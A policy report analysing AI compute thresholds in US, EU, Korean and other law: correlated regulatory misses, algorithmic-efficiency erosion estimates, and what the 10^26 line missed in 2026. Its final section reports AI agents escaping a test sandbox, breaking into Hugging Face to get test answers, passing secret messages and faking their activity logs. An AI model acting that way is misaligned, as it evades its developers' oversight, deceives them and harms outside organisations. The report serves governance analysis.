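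Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of independence. A later NASA project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. By Knight and Leveson's account, it also rejected independence, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. Diversity can still improve reliability, and Knight and Leveson never said their experiment showed it was useless. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three programs from that experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

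*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

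Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which the other two members of a group could outvote. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile of failures, groups failed on 419 inputs, compared with 429 for single programs. For regulators, this suggests that a second opinion protects well against one country's unusually bad rule but poorly against an error that most countries make.

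Nobody can measure θ for AI rules the way these experiments measured it for programs, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models to test the rules on. But the experiments do show that having different authors is only weak evidence that the errors will differ.

### Thresholds at different heights

When regulators set compute thresholds at different levels, those with higher thresholds miss every model that those with lower thresholds miss. The models that all of them miss are therefore the ones that the regulator with the lowest threshold misses.

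Suppose that thresholds at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 miss 20%, 30% and 40% of dangerous models. All three miss the same 20%, because any model below the lowest threshold is also below the other two. Multiplying the three figures would give 2.4%, but that wrongly treats the errors as independent. Adding a dozen regulators with thresholds at 10^26 would not change the shared miss rate, but raising the lowest threshold to 3 × 10^25 would increase it to 30%. The European threshold is the lowest of the main ones, and the Commission could enlarge the set of models that no compute threshold covers anywhere by raising it.

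Knight and Leveson found a nested pair by accident. Two of their programs had the same fault in the check for a straight line, which made one fail 231 times and the other only 37 times. Whenever the fault made the better program fail, the worse one failed too, so the worse program was useless as a backup for that fault.

The laws count slightly different operations, so a model could exceed the American threshold but not the European one. But its total would have to be more than ten times as large under the American count as under the European count.

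Regulators can also miss the same model because their figures come from the same source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the jurisdictions it compares all rely on compute totals that developers report themselves. A developer that underestimates its total, or lies about it, can mislead every regulator at once. In other fields, sharing even one part of a decision process can also lead to shared errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested prediction systems that shared training data and found that they reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. When the systems instead shared a large underlying model, the results depended on how each had adapted it.

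Some ways of building a model are hard for any training-compute threshold to handle. *Beyond Training* cites four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting the finished model compute for longer when people use it. A lower threshold would catch some of these models, but a rule that measures something other than training compute might catch them more directly.

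Triggers that measure different things can miss different models. A rule based on the number of users would catch a model trained with little compute that has millions of users, but miss a powerful one that a company uses only internally. A compute threshold would probably miss the first and catch the second. A test of dangerous abilities can fail for other reasons, such as the tester not knowing how to bring out what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that such a test also measures something closer to the danger than compute does.

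However, different triggers can still miss the same models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that regulators usually choose thresholds of compute, revenue or spending. All three tend to pick out large companies with expensive models, so each could miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. Replacing a compute threshold with one in dollars may add little more variety than changing the programming language did in the software experiment.

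### Requiring both conditions, or either

The same arithmetic applies to a single law with two conditions. If the law covers models that meet either condition, it misses only the dangerous models that meet neither. If it requires both, it misses every dangerous model that fails at least one. Suppose again that each condition alone misses 20% of dangerous models.

| Relation between the two conditions | Missed if either is enough | Missed if both are required |
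|---|---|---|
| Each catches best what the other finds hard | 1.75% | 38.25% |
| Independent errors | 4% | 36% |
| Shared hard cases | 6.25% | 33.75% |
| Identical errors | 20% | 20% |

The figures in each row add up to 40% because a model that both conditions miss is counted once for each condition. The more each condition catches what the other misses, the more a law gains by accepting either and the more it loses by requiring both. Adding a spending condition to a compute threshold excludes fewer extra models than adding a condition unrelated to compute, because large training runs are expensive anyway.

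Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms. If each condition wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, independently of the other, a law that applies when either is met flags 19% of them, and a law that requires both flags 1%. South Korea requires several criteria together, which reduces false alarms but means its law misses more harmful models.

The European rule is the more inclusive kind. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, covers a general-purpose model if it meets "any of the following conditions". One is that the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above the compute threshold. The other is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among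 the criteria for such a decision. These criteria measure things other than compute, so they could catch different models. But unlike the compute presumption, which applies automatically, this route helps only if officials notice a model and act.

A single well-built rule might therefore replace a variety of rules. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They say that separate employers' errors are correlated anyway, because people share biases and algorithms learn from overlapping data. They add that one shared algorithm could run all the separate tests and give each candidate the highest score from any of them. The equivalent for a threshold is to cover any model that meets either condition. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged the separate scores chose slightly better candidates than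 separate algorithms did, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm with a single score. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting the information for every test may cost too much in practice.

Their defence of ordinary shared algorithms is less helpful to regulators. They argue that a shared algorithm does not leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs is fixed and someone else gets the job. They accept that this changes if employers hire every candidate above a fixed score, since different algorithms would then let more people in. AI laws work like that, because they set no limit on how many models they cover. Different rules will therefore together cover more models than copies of one equally strict rule, and some of the additional models will be harmless.

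### When one catch is enough

All these joint-miss figures assume that a dangerous model does harm only if every regulator misses it. Littlewood and colleagues describe a safety system that works this way, in which either of two separate protection channels can shut down a plant. If regulators instead had to act by majority, diversity could increase the share of models missed. Suppose that each of three regulators misses 60% of some hard class of models, with independent errors. All three would miss 21.6% of the class, but a majority would miss 64.8%, more than the 60% that one regulator acting alone would miss.

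Whether one regulator can protect everyone depends on what it can make a developer do. If it requires the developer to fix a model that people everywhere use through the same service, the fix may protect all of them. But if it can only keep the model out of its own market, people elsewhere remain exposed. A developer may also prefer to leave a market rather than change the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the parameters that allow anyone to run it, no regulator can recall the copies, so catching the model helps people elsewhere only if it happens before release.

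In the earlier example, three regulators each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If a country is protected half the time when its own regulator misses a model but at least one of the others catches it, its people are exposed to 10.4% of dangerous models. The figure would be 0.8% if foreign catches always protected them and 20% if they never did, the same as with identical triggers. A country therefore benefits little from diverse rules if other regulators' actions rarely protect it.

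The history of medicines shows that countries can keep using a drug after another country has withdrawn it as unsafe. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that 43 of the products were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in only one country. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* dates the first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole to 1952. Norway and Sweden were the first to withdraw it, in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with new warnings. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* reports that thioridazine, a drug for psychosis withdrawn in 2005 because it could disturb the heart's rhythm, was still on Mozambique's list in 2017.

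Not all of these differences are failures. Some of the medicines may have been on sale in only a few countries, and regulators can reasonably disagree about whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. AI models that a company runs on its own servers should be easier to correct than medicines, because the company can change the model for all its users at once. Models with published weights are harder to correct because many people can run their own copies, much as many manufacturers can produce the same drug.

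Even when regulators cannot control a model abroad, they can still help each other by sharing what they learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models from different developers often have the same weaknesses, and that a trick for bypassing one model's safeguards may work on many others. A regulator that discovers such a trick could alert other regulators to models that their own rules had missed. The report recommends channels for passing such findings to everyone who may need to act, and suggests using them for incident reports too. A regulator in Seoul or Brussels can read the transparency reports that developers publish under California's law, but may learn of incident reports only if the state passes them on.

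## How fast do efficiency gains erode a common threshold?

A threshold fixed in FLOP goes out of date faster when the halving time is shorter. The halving time is how long better algorithms and data take to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. Published estimates for language models range from about two months to a year and a half. Eight months has been the usual figure since 2024, but most estimates that use data from after 2023 are shorter.

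### How researchers measure efficiency

Most researchers estimate efficiency gains from models that developers have already released. The cleanest method would be to train large models with each year's techniques and compare how much compute they need to reach the same performance, but this costs too much at the scale of the leading models.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law:

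L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to the data. They then let each parameter and each token count for more in later years, as though a newer model were larger and had read more text than it really had. If a model's effective parameters double every T_N months and its effective data every T_D months, its effective compute doubles every T months, where

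T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If, hypothetically, the doubling times were 24 months for parameters and 12 for data, the doubling time for effective compute, T, would be 8 months. T is also the time it takes for the compute needed to halve. After comparing about 90 versions of the model, the team estimated T at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

That interval is probably too narrow. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date, but those with the most compute may also have the best techniques, which would make the two effects hard to separate. Anson Ho reviews the field, including his own papers, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and concedes that this objection, from the researcher Parker Whitfill, could be "quite a devastating rebuttal". The central figure of the 2024 estimate is still a threefold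 fall each year, but he gives a recalculated range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, or halving times of 20 months to 2 months.

### From October 2023 to December 2026

If a model with some ability first took C0 operations to train, then after t months it takes

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the halving time in months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, 37 months before December 2026. With a halving time of 8 months, that is 4.6 halvings, which divide the requirement by about 25. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations when he signed the order now takes about 4 × 10^24. With h = 5 it takes 6 × 10^23, and with h = 14 it takes 1.6 × 10^25. In all three cases the model is now below the American threshold, and only in the slowest is it still above the European one.

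The starting point is hypothetical because no known model had reached 10^26 operations in 2023. It represents the weakest model the order would have covered if developers had kept using that year's methods.

A threshold ten times lower lasts only a fixed period longer. Ten is about 2^3.3, so the requirement has to halve another 3.3 times to pass the lower threshold, which takes 27 months at h = 8. The European Union gained those 27 months by choosing 10^25.

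By the same calculation, a developer who stops just short of 10^26 operations today gets a model that would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 operations with the methods of October 2023.

### Newer estimates

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end in the year of the executive order. Later studies use newer models and broader tests, and most find faster progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a score on a single scale of capability. They then treated a model's score as the sum of two parts:

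capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The team estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual fall, while using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a twentyfold one.

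*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any model that had reached it before. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to score above 20. The compute needed for that score fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025, or about 150-fold in all. Across all the scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

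The individual results range from a twofold fall a year at one score to a 30,000-fold fall at another. A critic suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were inflating the average because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. Scher removed both, and the average dropped to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this but still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Their forecasts were still similar. Scher expected the compute needed for a high score to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

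Catch-up is the right quantity for judging a threshold because a regulator needs to know how little compute now suffices for a given ability, by any method, including learning from a stronger model. An economist forecasting the next leading model should exclude models that learned from a stronger one, because the forecast depends on what better methods add at the largest scale.

In his review, Ho's best guess for all training is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He has doubts about this estimate because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, although their designs are fairly similar. He also compares GPT-3 with the much newer gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with about the same amount of compute. The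 newer model's better score on a test of general knowledge implies a gain of only two- to fivefold a year.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for that gain experimentally by replacing the improvements in a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with older alternatives. Together, the improvements they tested made the transformer only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the design that came before it.

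Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained both designs at several sizes, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between parameters and data, had cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together these come to a factor of roughly 3,400, or 2.1-fold a year. This is a long extrapolation, because the 2023 budgets were more than ten thousand times larger than those of the experiments.

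Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

LSTMs are the wrong starting point for a threshold dating from October 2023, because developers were already using transformers and Chinchilla scaling by then. Those two changes account for 88% of the gain in this reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale, but they cannot have eroded the threshold since it was set. The 2.1-fold rate and the 2024 estimate are therefore of little use for estimating erosion over the three years that matter here. Erosion since the order must come from later improvements, such as better data and better post-training.

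Patel and Han measured the contribution of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models using the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The combined gain, measured separately, was 1.57-fold a year. This is probably a low estimate, because the experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model and left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

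The table applies each rate to the 37 months since the executive order.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time (months) | Needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 | Extra time from a threshold ten times lower (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 18 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 37 |
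| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 2.8-fold | 8 | 4 × 10^24 | 27 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 | 4 × 10^23 | 15 |
| Ho's review | 10-fold | 3.6 | 8 × 10^22 | 12 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3 | 2 × 10^22 | 10 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 | 3 × 10^20 | 7 |

The last row cannot be right over three years. One A100 chip at full speed performs 3 × 10^20 operations in less than two weeks, and nobody has trained a model better than GPT-4 with so little compute. Efficiency may improve very fast for a few months after a new ability appears, when the first model to have it used more compute than necessary, and then improve more slowly.

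The evidence best fits a three- to tenfold fall each year in the compute needed to train an equally capable model. At those rates, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take between 3 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^22 in December 2026. Even a fall of just over 2.1-fold a year would bring such a model below Europe's threshold of 10^25 within those 37 months.

Prices seem to support the lower end of that range, but they are weak evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of this to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a similar figure to match the rate for pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the match a coincidence, since prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training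 it. The second view is more convincing for thresholds, because developers often train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, so the price of a given performance can fall while the training compute rises.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Halving times reflect how much ability each operation yields on average. Some ways of using compute yield far more than others, and some of the compute that contributes to a model is not counted toward the legal threshold.

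Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks, is the clearest case where compute can add more ability than the same amount used in pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The European and Californian laws count an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training, even when it adds much more ability.

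OpenAI's models show that a more capable model can use less training compute. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is one of the few models that Epoch AI places above 10^26 operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5, released later that year, used less training compute because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models. GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold, and outsiders can only estimate how much compute OpenAI added to train its successors.

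Distillation and synthetic data raise a different problem, because part of the compute behind a model's abilities was spent on training another model. Ho's review cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its parent's performance with 3% of the parent's training compute. A developer who trains on text written by a stronger model gains in a similar way. If the parent model is above a threshold, regulators will at least have had a chance to examine those abilities in the parent first.

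None of the counts include the compute used to run a model. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved on some benchmarks as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. People disagree about how much this weakens a training threshold. Scher considers the cost of running models too small to stop most bad actors, and cites an experiment in which each successful software exploit cost about $24. The same critic replied that running costs still matter for the hardest tasks models can do. If Scher is right, a model's training compute is a poor guide to what a determined user can get from it.

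In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) trace the legal side of these problems to statutes that don't fully specify which earlier and later computation belongs to a model. Executive Order 14110, for instance, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators adjust the total when a developer has built on an existing model. This would bring the count closer to the model's ability, but regulators would have to estimate how much compute each technique saves, and those estimates are as uncertain as the halving times.

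### The frontier grows too

Efficiency gains lower the compute needed for a given ability, but the leading developers keep training with more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year.

Improvements in hardware have the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. In March 2024, Clark put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at $69 million. At that rate of improvement, the same run would cost about $23 million by December 2026.

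In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models ten times larger received about ten times as much compute in total. The figures below are running totals, with 90% intervals in brackets.

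| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell within its intervals. Since then, it seems to have forecast too many models above 10^26. The Epoch AI figures that CSIS cites for May 2026 show three such models. That is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025 and far below the 12 to 38 forecast for the end of 2026.

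Those figures are too incomplete to settle the matter. They include only about 18 models above 10^25, although Epoch AI had counted around 30 in April 2025. The number of models ever trained cannot fall, so the later list must be narrower. Many developers also no longer publish the information outsiders need to estimate training compute. Still, part of the shortfall at 10^26 may be real. Kumar and Manning assumed that the largest models would keep taking their usual share of compute, but at least OpenAI spent much of 2025 improving a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, had added to doubts about ever-larger pre-training runs.

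Growth at the frontier adds models above the threshold, while efficiency gains make the models below it more capable, so a law can cover more models every year and still miss more of the dangerous ones. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early critique, presents this as a dilemma for lawmakers. If they raise the threshold to keep up with the frontier, smaller developers soon reach the same abilities without oversight. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Heim and Koessler accept better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, and a growing burden on small companies, or evidence that the covered models are safe, as reasons to raise it.

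### Who reaches a dangerous ability first?

Sara Hooker's 2024 critique concludes that thresholds written into law are "likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She argues that efficiency gains erode the thresholds and that some techniques improve a model without adding to its training compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of a better algorithm. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level with the same budget. The developer with the largest budget therefore reaches a new ability first and has advanced further by the time a smaller one catches up. On this account, the most capable models stay above the threshold, so regulators can examine a dangerous ability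 in those models before it appears in models below the threshold.

The erosion formula gives the amount of warning regulators get. If the leading developer first reaches an ability with R times the compute of the threshold, the ability becomes available below the threshold after h × log2(R) months, where h is the halving time in months. If the leader uses 5 × 10^26 operations and the halving time is 8 months, a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 gets 19 months of warning, and one with a threshold of 10^25 gets 45. With Ho's halving time of 3.6 months, they get 8 and 20 months.

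Regulators could have more warning if efficiency gains depend on scale, because smaller developers would then benefit less from new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help developers who lack the compute to exploit them. But it adds that a lasting shortage of compute might lead researchers to look for algorithms suited to small training runs.

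Pilz, Heim and Brown have a good answer to the worry that thresholds will stop covering the frontier, but it depends on the leading developers staying ahead through larger training runs, and GPT-5 shows that they don't always do so. Their argument is less reassuring about abilities that stay dangerous however far the frontier moves. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it matters little that a better one exists, and once such models take less than 10^26 operations to train, they fall below the threshold. For abilities that society can defend against, such as finding flaws in software, the months of warning may be enough to fix the flaws. Kumar and Manning raise the same issue about thresholds defined relative to the largest model. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of that model's training compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, but it would suit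 only risks that depend on a model's distance from the frontier.

Efficiency gains also make a threshold harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that lowering the threshold works only while dangerous training runs need large computing clusters that governments can monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough for such a run, no compute threshold would help.

### When the number is the same everywhere

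When the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls below 10^26 operations, it falls below the threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea at the same time, apart from small differences in what each law counts.

A new law that reuses an old threshold does not undo the erosion since that threshold was first set. The threshold in New York's RAISE Act will be 38 months old when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10^24 operations to cover the same abilities as the executive order did in October 2023. Unless someone uses an updating clause, a jurisdiction that copies 10^26 in 2028 will start with a threshold as outdated as everyone else's.

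If regulators set different thresholds, they would lose coverage one at a time. Suppose again that a developer first reaches a dangerous ability with 5 × 10^26 operations and that the compute needed halves every 3.6 months. If four regulators set different thresholds, each half the previous one and starting at 10^26, they would lose automatic coverage of models with that ability after about 8, 12, 16 and 19 months. Those with lower thresholds could warn the others what they were seeing. If all four set their thresholds at 10^26, they would all lose coverage after about 8 months. Only the European Commission would still cover such models automatically, and it would lose them a year later.

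## What did the 10^26 line miss in 2026?

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them were frontier models, among the most capable available. Outsiders had already suspected that several leading models were below 10^26 FLOP, but they had only estimates, whereas Anthropic knows its own totals.

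In the same year, AI models broke into another company's systems with no human directing them, the first publicly known case of its kind. California's SB 53 apparently did not require a report of the break-in. The law's compute threshold excluded the Claude models, but that was not the main reason for the missing report.

### Claude models below the threshold

McCandlish did not name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic had counted the operations.

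The names matter because Anthropic sells models in several sizes, and nobody expected the small ones to exceed 10^26. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations so they could fix the flaws. If Mythos Preview was below the threshold, SB 53 excluded a model that its developer thought too risky for general release, which is a more serious gap than excluding only smaller models.

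The European Union's threshold of 10^25 very likely covers these models, though nobody can be sure without the totals. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). It also said that future models would be much bigger. At Clark's 2024 estimate of about $7 million in chip costs for 10^25 operations, $30 million would pay for around 4 × 10^25. The frontier models of 2026 probably used at least that much compute.

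Some of the models may be above California's legal threshold if McCandlish was giving figures for pre-training alone, because SB 53's total also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a fifth of a model's compute goes to these later stages, roughly the share that Erben and colleagues report for DeepSeek's R1, any model with more than 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would exceed 10^26 in total.

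Even if every figure counts compute the way the law does, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. If most of the year's Claude models were below the threshold, at least one was presumably above it, and one is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer that must publish a safety framework. But the duties to publish a transparency report at release and to tell the state about critical incidents apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap matters more for a developer that would rather not publish them.

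These models count as misses only if they could cause the kind of event SB 53 is meant to prevent, one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier model is more likely to cause such harm than an older one, but the disclosure contains no evidence that any particular Claude model could. The disclosure also supports Anthropic's own proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25, but that change would bring more of the company's models under the rules, so Anthropic had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

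### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) outlines the incident. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, seemingly without a person telling them to. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

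Anthropic then reviewed about 140,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests that an outside partner had left connected to the internet. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. She also asked whether lawmakers should lower the threshold, now that less capable models were doing dangerous things (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

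Guru seems to have meant that the model was less capable, so her example does not show how much compute was used to train it. But the example does support the warning in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may become dangerous.

### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires a report only when the model is above the compute threshold and the event is a "critical safety incident" as the law defines it. Either condition could have excluded the breach, and officials have not clearly stated which one did.

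Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the hearing that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", but did not say which threshold. He was following up on a remark by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She then listed the tests as she understood them: compute, spending, deaths or injuries to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. SB 53 has a revenue test, not a spending test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, takes her remark to be about the severity of an incident. It makes more sense as a remark about compute, because a company cannot meet a test based on harm until something has gone wrong.

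The definition of an incident is the better-supported explanation. Arnold and Llerena find that it has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The breach caused no harm of that kind. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only under further conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models did bypass restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide it.
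- The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is arguably met, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and not deception.
- The deception must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the breach did limited financial damage and no physical harm.

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. Later evidence strengthens the case on deception. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the research organisation METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The main remaining obstacle is showing an increase in catastrophic risk.

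Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the statute than the simpler explanation in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED says the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute also covers a category of incident that requires no injury, and its exclusion is narrower than KQED suggests.

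Other evidence also favours the definition over the compute threshold as the explanation. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. That reason concerns the kind of event, not the size of the model. Mission Local also reports that the law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta. A narrow definition explains all of these cases, while the compute threshold explains them only if every model involved was below 10^26. Snow also said that state officials had briefed the developers on their reporting duties under SB 53, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed the companies were outside the law.

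Compute may also have been a reason that no report was required. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 would make OpenAI a frontier developer, but the duty to report depends on the model in the incident. A lower threshold alone would not have led to a report, because the definition would still have excluded the breach. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the 10^26 threshold, although commentators often cite it as a failure of SB 53 as a whole.

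### A law that waits for the harm

SB 53's drafters had foreseen this type of event. KPMG's (2026) comparison of the California and New York laws lists conduct that counts towards catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, but on too small a scale to count. Yet SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), present incident reports as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A definition that mostly requires people to have been hurt doesn't serve that purpose well.

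Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the incident. The incident probably met SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, which included a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. But the bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so his claim depends on training-compute totals that OpenAI has not disclosed.

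A mandatory report might also have contained very little. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. OpenAI's voluntary account gave more detail, and Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was probably more useful than anything the state would have received under SB 53. But because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could limit what outside groups investigated. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

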